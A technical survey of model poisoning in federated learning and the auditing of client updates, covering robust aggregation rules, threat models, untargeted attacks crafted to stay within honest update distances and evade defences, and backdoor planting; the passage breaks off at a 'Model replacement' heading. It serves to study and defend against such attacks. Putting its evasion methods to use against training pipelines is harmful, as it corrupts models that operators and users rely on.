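# Model poisoning in federated learning and the auditing of client updates

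## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what an auditor can see

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because typed text and photographs are good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard. It distinguishes cross-device systems, with up to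 ten billion phones or sensors, from cross-silo systems, in which about 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together.

The server has to trust much of what the clients send. In model poisoning, a malicious client sends an update designed to damage the shared model or to plant a chosen error in it. One defence is an auditor, either the server itself or a party working with it, that examines each client's update before it enters the model. Each update is a long vector, and the auditor has to find the ones that do not belong with the rest. Two classical statistical tools suit this task. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, adjusted for the group's spread and correlation. A mixture model describes data as a blend of several overlapping distributions.

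### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them the current global model, a vector $w_t$ that lists all the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters). Client $k$ splits its data into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the error, $\nabla \ell(w; b)$, and takes a small step against it, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. After one or more passes over its data the client holds a model of its own, $w^k_{t+1}$. The difference between that model and the one it received is its update, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then computes

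$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' models. The weights sum to one, so the two forms give the same result.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, and their updates for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. Their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the parameter moves by 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.1. Avent and colleagues estimate that the server in a typical cross-device system samples 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

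Each client sends the server one vector and one count. A small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, so every update to it is a list of that many numbers. The server never receives the training examples, their labels or any record of the training. It cannot check that a client ran the prescribed program or trained at all.

The server also relies on each client to report how many examples it holds. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) built an attack that exploits this in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. If ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them declares 9,100, its weight in the average rises from 10% to 91%, and its vector need not look unusual. An auditor that examines only the vectors will miss the false count. The obvious remedy is to cap the weights or make them equal.

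How much else the auditor knows depends on the setting. In a cross-silo system, the server can identify each organisation and receives an update from it every round, so it can compare that organisation's updates across rounds. In a typical cross-device system, the server cannot address clients individually, and any one phone will probably take part only once. Some systems also use secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, not the individual vectors.

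### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data on a client, which then trains as prescribed. A common form is label flipping, such as relabeling every 0 as a 9 and every 1 as an 8 in a digit-recognition task. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update, whether or not they also altered the data.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between data poisoning and model poisoning with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No training data can make unmodified training software report a gradient of 7, but a client that writes its own update can report any value. A data poisoner is therefore limited to updates that some dataset could produce, but it needs far less access because it never has to break into the training software. Defences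 transfer only from model poisoning to data poisoning. As Avent and colleagues pointed out, poisoned data reach the server only through an update, so a method that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands data poisoning.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack causes a chosen error and leaves accuracy elsewhere normal. A targeted attack is called a backdoor if a trigger sets off the error. For example, an attacker might add a small mark to pictures of green cars and teach the model to label any green car with that mark as a bird. The two categories can overlap, because a targeted attack that ties its error to a feature that happens to appear in every test image is in effect untargeted.

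Many authors call untargeted attackers "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) defines model poisoning as untargeted, whereas most other authors, and the definitions above, include targeted attacks too.

### Auditing and robust aggregation

Under plain averaging, a single client can move the result anywhere. For example, if five clients have equal weights and the four honest ones each send 1 for some parameter, the fifth can make the average −1 by sending −9, since (4 − 9)/5 = −1. The model then takes a step of the size the honest clients agreed on, but in the opposite direction.

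Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of bad updates can move only a limited distance. Four rules recur throughout the literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Here it is 1.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed number from both ends and averages the rest. With one value dropped from each end, it also gives 1.
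- Krum works on whole updates. For each update the server adds up the distances to its nearest neighbours, and it keeps the single update with the smallest sum.
- Norm clipping, also known as norm bounding, shrinks every update longer than a set threshold down to that threshold and then averages. With a threshold of 2, the −9 becomes −2 and the average is 0.4.

Some of these rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, split among 1,000 clients with dissimilar data.

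| Rule | Result for 1, 1, 1, 1, −9 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | 86.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 84.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 86.6 |
| Krum | 1 | 46.9 |
| Norm clipping | 0.4 | 86.6 |

Krum does badly here, probably because it discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum, a variant that repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates, reached 86.2%. Both methods compute the distance between every pair of updates, which in a round of 5,000 clients means about 12.5 million pairs of very long vectors. Norm clipping is simpler because it computes only one length per client.

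An auditor judges each update first, and the server combines only those that pass. In the five-client example, an auditor measuring distance from the centre of the group would flag the −9, and the average of the remaining four would be 1. The median is also 1, but auditing identifies a suspect client, so the server can refuse that client's next update or investigate the account behind it. The suspicion can be wrong, because an honest client with unusual data may also send a value far from the rest. The median passes over such a value without marking the client as suspect, whereas an auditor who flags it produces a false positive, and the model loses whatever it could have learned from that client.

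Wang and colleagues divide defences the same way, into methods that evaluate each local update and methods that change how the server aggregates updates, and note that designers usually combine the two. Krum falls between them because it discards whole updates without classifying the clients that sent them as honest or malicious. A server can also audit updates first and then clip those that pass, which limits the effect of any malicious update the audit misses.

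Most methods of both kinds need honest clients to be in the majority. If three of the five clients send −9, the median is −9, and the two honest clients are the outliers. Of the sixteen entries from the defence literature that Shi and colleagues compared, eleven require malicious clients to number fewer than half. Most of the other five use outside information, such as a clean dataset on the server. Trimmed mean and Krum also need an estimate of how many malicious clients are in the round, which the server rarely has.

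### The choices in a threat model

A claim that an auditor catches attacks means little unless its author states what the attacker can do. The main assumptions to state are what share of clients is malicious, what those clients know, whether they work together, whether one person can pose as many clients, and whether the server is honest.

The server sends the global model to every client it samples, so a model poisoner has the full set of parameters whenever one of its clients takes part. Some attack designers also assume that the attacker can read the honest clients' updates before writing its own. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and would risk missing the round's deadline. They assume that malicious clients know only their own data and what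 other malicious clients have shared with them. The attacker may also know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows which aggregation rule the server uses.

Collusion changes what the auditor should look for. In most published attacks, one attacker computes a malicious update and the others submit the same vector or a slightly varied one. A cluster of near-identical vectors is suspicious because honest clients with different data seldom agree so closely, but it can also pull the apparent centre of the group towards itself. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack without this coordination. Each infected device computes an honest update from local data and adds a perturbation in a preset direction, with its size based on the sequence of global models the device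 has received. The devices exchange nothing during training, but they pursue the same goal because they all carry the same malware.

One attacker can pose as hundreds of clients by registering fake identities. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) observed in *Fake or Compromised?* that research had split into two lines of work. One assumes that the attacker takes over real devices, but under 1% of them. The other assumes that the attacker registers fake clients, which make up more than 10% of all clients. Fake clients are easy to create but hold no real data, so their updates are cruder.

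Mozaffari and colleagues then estimated the cost of an attack that combines compromised and fake clients. The attacker takes over a handful of real devices, trains an image generator on the pictures found there, and supplies hundreds of fake clients with synthetic pictures. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a server using the coordinate-wise median, with 20% of clients malicious. Fake clients alone cut the model's accuracy to 32.8%. With 200 compromised real clients, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. One compromised client and 249 fakes brought it to 13.3%. Assuming that control of a hijacked device costs one dollar and that one device in a hundred runs the target application, the attack with only fake clients costs $251, the one with only compromised clients $20,000, and the combined attack $250. The prices are guesses, but the ratio between them depends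 mostly on how rare the target application is. Where a system cannot verify its clients, an auditor should expect many malicious clients whose updates look fairly natural.

Someone who controls the server can alter the model directly, and inspecting client updates will not help. Auditing therefore requires an honest server, and clients must let that server, or its auditor, examine their individual updates.

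### How many attackers a round contains

The share of malicious clients in the population matters to the auditor through the rounds it produces. If a fraction p of a large population is malicious and the server samples m clients at random, a round contains mp attackers on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1% and m = 50 the average is 0.5, and the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. For rounds of 50 clients the formula gives:

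| Malicious share of population | Average attackers per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 10 | over 99.99% |

The auditor faces a different kind of problem in each row. At 20%, practically every round contains a group of about ten attackers. At 1%, six rounds in ten contain no attacker, so every flag the auditor raises in them is a false positive. The remaining rounds usually contain just one attacker, and only about one round in 7,000 overall contains five or more. A method that splits each round's clients into an honest group and a malicious group will therefore usually be splitting clients who are all honest.

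The size of the round also matters. If the server samples 5,000 clients from a population with a malicious share of 0.01%, the average is again 0.5 attackers and the chance of at least one is again about 39%, but the auditor has to find one vector among 5,000. In a small round, attackers can make up a large share of the sample by chance. With a malicious share of 20% and only ten clients per round, they make up half or more of the sample in about 3% of rounds, and in those rounds any defence that relies on an honest majority is working from a false assumption.

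Many experiments skip this step and place a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that, in a simulation with 100 clients and ten sampled per round, an attacker who wants at least four of its clients in the sample 99% of the time must control at least 71 of the 100. They also calculated that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds when the server samples a tenth of the clients, and called such an attack almost impossible. But that figure is the chance that one particular client is sampled in all five rounds. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients has at least one in the sample in about 67% of rounds, and has a roughly 13% chance of having at least one in each of five consecutive rounds.

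### What share is realistic

Until 2021, most work on untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of clients. That year, Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that these percentages were unrealistic for production systems. Gboard had about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean controlling 250 million Android devices. For cross-device systems, they proposed ceilings of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which for Gboard would still be 1 million and 100,000 phones, respectively. They based these ceilings on surveys and discussions with practitioners rather than on measurements.

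They argue that compromising many clients would be expensive. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent an undetected botnet, or slip malicious code into a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and Android's own checks, and employ engineers to update the malicious training code whenever the app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too.

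They then ran attacks at these low shares, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients and 25 to 50 selected per round. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. With norm clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum in place, no attack at the proposed ceilings reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as the rules that require more computation. They attribute this robustness to client sampling, because most rounds contain no attacker at realistic shares.

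The result for the robust rules is solid within its scope, but the claim that even plain averaging is "highly robust" is weaker. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy under averaging from 85.4% to 76.4%, a loss most operators would consider significant. The paper's figures for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, are inconsistent, with a loss of ten points in the introduction and about two in the evaluation. The paper also measures success generously, by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, even though it reports that one model poisoner in one round can halt all further learning under plain averaging. A model that reached 83% before its first attack and then collapsed would therefore count as an 83% model. An operator who saved every version could restore the good one after noticing the collapse, but noticing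 it would already require a form of auditing.

The study also leaves out targeted attacks, for which a small share is less reassuring. Avent and colleagues cite work in which a single poisoned update was enough to plant a backdoor.

Later papers differ widely in how far they accept the criticism. *Fake or Compromised?*, which shares an author with the 2021 study, accepts it for Gboard and Siri but argues that applications built on third-party software may still be vulnerable to large numbers of fake clients. *BadSampler* (2024) uses the 2021 study's parameter ranges in its experiments and aims for an attack that works within them. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), which describes a method for helping existing attacks evade defences, includes a test with 10% malicious clients. The method strengthened attacks less in a cross-device system than in a cross-silo one, because the server did not select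 the attackers in every round, but it still strengthened them in 23 of 24 cases when clients held similar data.

Chen and colleagues largely agreed with the 2021 study. They tested attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients, random sampling, plain averaging and devices of unequal speed and connection. Several attacks that look strong under idealised conditions lost their effect or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, and results varied widely between datasets. Yet their "practical" range is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning, so even critics of inflated threat models disagree on a realistic share of malicious clients. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they reviewed, eleven had no protection against poisoning, and the other three offered Krum or its relative Bulyan. On this evidence, an auditor would often be the only defence.

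Mouri and colleagues took the opposite view in 2026. They accept that running a coordinated botnet is impractical but argue that an attacker does not need one, because malware can spread on its own, recognise a federated learning app and poison its updates without contacting its operator. Their attack got past eight defences on six datasets, and they conclude that federated learning is substantially less secure than people had believed. Such malware avoids the difficulty of coordination, but the attacker must still infect the devices and keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app. They cite Triada and Joker as evidence that malware does infect devices at scale. They describe their Gboard scenario as hypothetical.

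Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in cross-silo systems, because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would face criminal liability. These reasons concern motive and opportunity. Client sampling gives no further protection, because every member takes part in every round. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest or hacked member supplies 10% of the updates in each round.

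## Attacks that degrade the whole model

An untargeted attacker can submit any vector that makes the merged update train the model badly, because the attack doesn't aim for a particular error. These vectors range from random numbers, which almost any check would flag, to subtle ones that lie no further from the centre of the group than honest updates do. Attack designers moved towards subtler vectors once robust aggregation had made very large values ineffective.

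### Random noise, flipped signs and scaling

In a noise attack, each malicious client sends Gaussian random numbers instead of its update. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, point out that noise does more harm as training converges, because honest updates vary less by then. Noise mainly changes the update's length. In the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters, a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter produces a vector of length 0.01 × √1,663,370, or about 12.9, however short the honest updates are. The direction is also unusual, because a random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the average honest update, whereas honest updates usually share some common direction.

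Sign flipping changes the direction completely. The client computes an honest update Δ and sends −λΔ, where λ is a positive number. With λ = 1 the length stays normal and only the direction is wrong. That does limited damage under plain averaging. If a share p of equally weighted clients flips its updates and every honest update is close to the average $\bar\Delta$, the server obtains

$$(1-p)\,\bar\Delta - p\lambda\,\bar\Delta = (1 - p - p\lambda)\,\bar\Delta .$$

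With p = 20% and λ = 1, the model still moves in the right direction, at 60% of its normal speed. It stops at λ = 4 and moves backwards above that. To reverse the model's progress, the attacker therefore has to scale the flipped update to more than four times the normal length, which makes it easy to spot. Norm clipping largely undoes this scaling, because scaling changes only the update's length.

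In a variant called inner-product manipulation, the attacker sends a small negative multiple of the honest updates' sum. This exploits a gap that Zhang and colleagues explain: most robust aggregation rules guarantee only that the aggregate stays within some distance of the honest mean. If the honest mean for a parameter is 0.1 and honest values typically vary by 1, an aggregate of −0.1 is very close to the mean but moves the parameter the wrong way.

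"Gaussian noise" means different things in different experiments. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) fitted a Gaussian to the clients' own values for each parameter and drew the malicious values from it. This noise has the same mean and spread as the honest values, so it should have little effect, as was the case in most of their tests. With trimmed mean on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the noise raised the error rate from 6% to 7%. Noise centred on zero with a freely chosen width is a harsher test.

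### Pushing the aggregate backwards

Fang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to defeat robust rules. They start from the direction in which each parameter would move without an attack. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter j would rise and −1 if it would fall. Let w be the global model that the server would compute without the attack, and w′ the one it computes with it. In each round the attacker looks for malicious models that maximise

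$$s^{T}(w - w')$$

given the server's aggregation rule. Suppose an honest round would change two parameters by +0.3 and −0.2, and the attack turns these changes into −0.1 and +0.1. The objective is then (0.3 + 0.1) + (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the deviation without regard to direction. That worked against Krum but was much weaker against trimmed mean and the median.

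The form of the malicious update depends on the aggregation rule. Krum keeps only one update, so the attacker needs it to select a malicious one. The attack subtracts the same amount λ from every parameter that would have risen and adds it to every parameter that would have fallen, where λ is the largest value for which Krum still selects the malicious update. The other malicious clients send nearly the same vector, so the update has close neighbours. All its entries have the same absolute value, whereas the entries of an honest update vary widely, but Krum does not check for this difference.

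Attacks on trimmed mean and the median set each parameter of the malicious update at or just past the edge of the honest range. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4, for an average of 2.5, and the attacker sends 0.9. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end discards the 0.9, but it also discards the honest 4, and the result is 2. Sending −1,000 would also give 2, so an attacker facing such a rule can stay near the honest values without weakening the attack.

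The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All clients took part in every round and held moderately dissimilar data. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and 569 breast cancer records. The table gives the error rates of neural networks in percent. The second figure in each cell is for an attacker who knows only the malicious clients' data and models, and the third is for one who knows every client's.

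| Dataset | Krum: no attack / partial / full | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Krum failed almost completely on the image datasets, while rules that combine many clients' updates held up better. The attacks became effective once malicious clients made up more than 10% to 15% of those selected. Training error kept falling throughout, so an operator who monitored only that would not have noticed the attacks.

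The attacker also has to know or guess the aggregation rule. On MNIST with a simpler model, an attack built for Krum raised the error under trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%. An attack built for trimmed mean did not affect Krum.

### Small shifts in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, dropped the need to know the rule. For each parameter j they take the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and every malicious client sends

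$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

with z around 1. The attack moves the mean of every coordinate by an ordinary amount. No single entry is remarkable, since about one honest client in six lies more than one standard deviation above the mean in any given coordinate.

The limit on z comes from the median. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, the attacker needs two honest values on its side to form a majority. Baruch and colleagues divide those two by all 50 clients and get a limit of z = 1.75. Zhang and colleagues give a version of the formula that divides by the 26 honest clients, which yields about 1.43 and fits the argument better.

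The limit is much lower with fewer attackers. The experiments used 51 clients, about 12 of them malicious, for which the same reasoning gives a maximum z of roughly 0.4, but they set z to 1 or 1.5. Malicious values that high are no longer the median, but they still raise it. With 12 high values among the 51, the median is the 26th smallest of the 39 honest values, which is about 0.4 standard deviations above the honest mean.

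When Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter in all clients' updates by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations reduced it to 77.8% and 17.5%, respectively.

A worked example shows how the shifts accumulate. Take a model with a million parameters, and let honest values for each parameter vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.001. An honest update then lies about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 unit from the centre of the group. A malicious update that adds one standard deviation to every parameter also lies exactly 1 unit from it. Now let 10 of 50 clients send that update and let the server average all 50:

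| | Displacement in one round | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, from the attack | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Whole model, from the attack | 0.2 | 20 |
| Whole model, from random variation among the 40 honest clients | 0.13 | 1.3 |

Over 100 rounds, the attack's effect grows a hundredfold because it points the same way each time, while random variation changes direction each round and grows only tenfold. The model ends up 20 units off course, although no client ever sent an update more than about 1 unit from the centre. The example assumes that the spread stays constant and ignores corrections from honest clients, which would slow the drift.

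On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and their updates shifted by one standard deviation (z = 1), accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (which runs Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean) and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging, which has no defence, lost the least because it dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum lost the most because it adopts only the update closest to its neighbours, without diluting it, and the malicious updates were identical. However, a single huge value can still corrupt a plain average.

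These results come from distributed training in which every worker holds a random slice of one dataset, and from a CIFAR-10 model that reached only 59.6% accuracy before any attack. The attack also depends on disagreement among honest clients, which *A Little Is Enough* describes in its conference version as a sufficiently high variance between the workers' gradients. When honest updates are nearly identical, a shift of one standard deviation is too small to do harm.

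### Staying within the distances between honest updates

Robust rules tend to reject an update that strays from the group, so an attacker can use the group's own width as the limit. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, built two attacks on that idea. Both start from the mean of the honest updates and move away from it in a fixed harmful direction d, such as the exact opposite of the mean:

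$$\Delta_{mal} = \bar\Delta + \gamma\, d$$

The attacker seeks the largest γ that a constraint allows. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{mal} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update:

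$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_{mal} - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The Min-Sum constraint lets the malicious update lie at most as far from the mean of the honest updates as the most distant honest client's update. This is because the sum of squared distances from a location to a fixed set of points depends only on how far that location is from the points' mean.

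Suppose four honest clients send the two-parameter updates (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Their mean is (1, 0), so the attacker moves left from there. The largest distance between honest updates is 4, and Min-Max stops at (−2, 0), which is 4 away from (2, 0). The largest sum of squared distances from one honest update to the others is 26, and Min-Sum stops at (−1, 0), where the sum is also 26. *FedGraM* (2025) describes both kinds of update as close to the honest ones but pointing the opposite way. Here both point opposite to the honest mean, and neither is more than 4 away from any honest update.

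If the server averages the four honest updates with one malicious update, the first parameter moves by 0.4 under Min-Max and 0.6 under Min-Sum, compared with 1 in an honest round. One such round slows training but does not reverse it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found Min-Sum generally stronger against Krum and Bulyan, which select updates close to their neighbours, and Min-Max stronger against trimmed mean. An attack's effect also depended heavily on the harmful direction chosen. In an attack tailored to Krum on MNIST, one direction reduced accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, while another raised it by 4.7 points.

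### When the attacker has to estimate

An attacker can send noise without knowing anything about honest updates, and can flip signs knowing only its own client's honest update. For inner-product manipulation, the attacker needs the sum of the honest clients' updates. The small-shift attack requires the mean and spread of each parameter across honest updates, while Min-Max and Min-Sum require the distances between those updates. Fang's attack requires the direction of the honest aggregate and, depending on the aggregation rule, either the range of honest values or the distances between honest updates.

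An attacker who cannot read other clients' updates can first train its own clients honestly and use the results as a sample of honest updates. Fang and colleagues found that, with 20% of clients malicious, an attacker using this method correctly guessed the direction of change for 72% of parameters when there were 50 clients and 76% when there were 100.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attackers that know the honest updates with attackers that estimate them. They trained AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost in each case, in that order.

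| Rule (accuracy without attack) | Fang | Small shift | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (53.5%) | 21.8 / 19.8 | 9.9 / 18.1 | 17.4 / 13.7 | 30.1 / 30.2 |
| Trimmed mean (67.7%) | 15.8 / 12.9 | 22.8 / 19.4 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 33.5 / 27.9 |
| Median (65.5%) | 12.9 / 12.6 | 20.7 / 19.7 | 34.7 / 34.1 | 39.6 / 39.5 |

Estimation weakened the attacks only slightly in this test. In a few cases the less informed attacker even did better, which the paper attributes to randomness between training runs. But all clients drew their data from the same distribution, so ten of them were a fair sample of the rest. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, estimation cut the accuracy loss from Fang's attack on Krum from 18.3 points to 1.9, and the loss from the small-shift attack on the median from 12.0 to 5.8. Min-Max weakened less, with its loss falling from 29.7 to 24.7 under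 trimmed mean.

The attacker also needs more than one honest update to estimate their spread, and an attacker with a single client in the round has only one. When 1% of clients are malicious and each round uses 50 clients, a round that includes any malicious clients usually includes just one. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the server select only ten of the 50 clients per round, the accuracy loss from a fully informed Min-Max attack under trimmed mean dropped from 41.6 points to 9.4.

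### What later tests found

All four subtle attacks date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers still use them as benchmarks. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) includes the small-shift attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum among its test attacks because earlier work had found untargeted attacks harder to detect than targeted ones. However, later experiments have given conflicting results about how dangerous each attack is.

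*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence. It treats them as scaled sign flipping in disguise. If the harmful direction is the opposite of the honest mean, the malicious update equals −λ times that mean, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert} - 1 .$$

Under plain averaging with 20% malicious clients, the model goes backwards only if λ exceeds 4. The constraint must then allow a γ of more than five times the length of the honest mean, which under Min-Sum requires some honest client to lie that far from the mean. Such distances are plausible when each gradient is computed on one small batch, because those gradients are noisy. When clients take many training steps before reporting, the noise partly cancels while the common direction builds up, so the constraint probably limits the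 attack more. *FedReview* notes that earlier tests had mostly used single gradients or few steps.

In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking of attacks depended on the dataset. The small-shift attack, inner-product manipulation and Min-Sum did the most damage on MNIST, while noise, sign flipping and Fang's attack did the most on CIFAR-10. The crude attacks thus did better on the harder task, although according to the paper, robust rules such as Krum and the median can stop noise and sign flipping effectively. An auditor cannot assume that a defence that withstands subtle attacks will also withstand simple ones.

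In 2026, Mouri and colleagues retested the older attacks to compare them with their own attack, XFED. In these tests, 20% of clients were malicious and had no access to honest clients' updates. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. FLAME is a defence that groups updates by direction, clips those it keeps and adds noise.

| Dataset and defence | Fang | Small shift | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
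|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain averaging | 85.2 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 21.3 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| MNIST, FLAME | not tested | 11.3 | 34.1 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 72.2 | 38.9 | 22.1 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 52.4 | 38.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | not tested | 62.2 | 28.4 | 28.2 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that the small-shift attack is ineffective in most cases once the server has a defence. Their MNIST figures support this, but on CIFAR-10 the attack caused losses of 38.6 points under trimmed mean and 62.2 under FLAME, each more than twice the loss from Min-Max. Min-Max and Min-Sum did substantial damage when there was no defence, contrary to the findings in *FedReview*. However, Mouri and colleagues describe clients that take a single gradient step, the condition that favours these attacks.

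The results for trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 also contradict those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Both studies used 50 clients, ten attackers, AlexNet and similar data on every client. In the 2021 study, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 38.7 points and Fang's attack by 12.9, while in the 2026 study Min-Max lowered it by 16.0 and Fang's attack by 52.4. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since the 2021 study counted the best accuracy the model reached in any round and the 2026 study averaged the last tenth of the rounds. The models' accuracy before the attack also differed, at 67.7% in one study and 80.4% in the other. Neither difference clearly explains why the order reversed, so a defence tested against only one of these attacks may not have faced the more damaging one for its setup.

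## Attacks that plant a chosen error

A targeted attacker trains for the chosen error and for ordinary accuracy at once, in the simplest form by minimising the sum of two losses,

$$L(w) = \ell(w; D_{\text{ordinary}}) + \ell(w; D_{\text{chosen}})$$

where $D_{\text{ordinary}}$ is normal data with correct labels and $D_{\text{chosen}}$ contains the chosen inputs with the attacker's labels. The first term keeps the model's ordinary accuracy high, so an operator who watches that accuracy gets no warning. CIFAR-10 contains about 30 pictures of green cars among its 60,000. A model that called every one of them a bird would lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy over the whole set.

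How easily an operator can detect the error depends on the inputs the attacker chooses. Label flipping affects a whole class, for example by making the model read every 7 as a 1. Sevens make up about a tenth of all digits, so an operator who checks accuracy for each class will notice the error. The attack also mainly changes the last layer's weights for those two classes, so some auditors measure those weights separately.

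A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, which clean test data lack. If the trigger is a pattern of pixels, the attacker has to alter each picture they want the model to misclassify. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, concentrated on "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a feature already present in the input, such as a racing stripe on a car or the opening words of a sentence. Users then trigger the error themselves with unaltered pictures or sentences.

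An attacker can also use rare natural inputs instead of a trigger, which Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) call an edge-case backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, they taught a CIFAR-10 model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of that airline's planes, so the mistake would not show up on the honest clients' data or the test set.

### Model replacement

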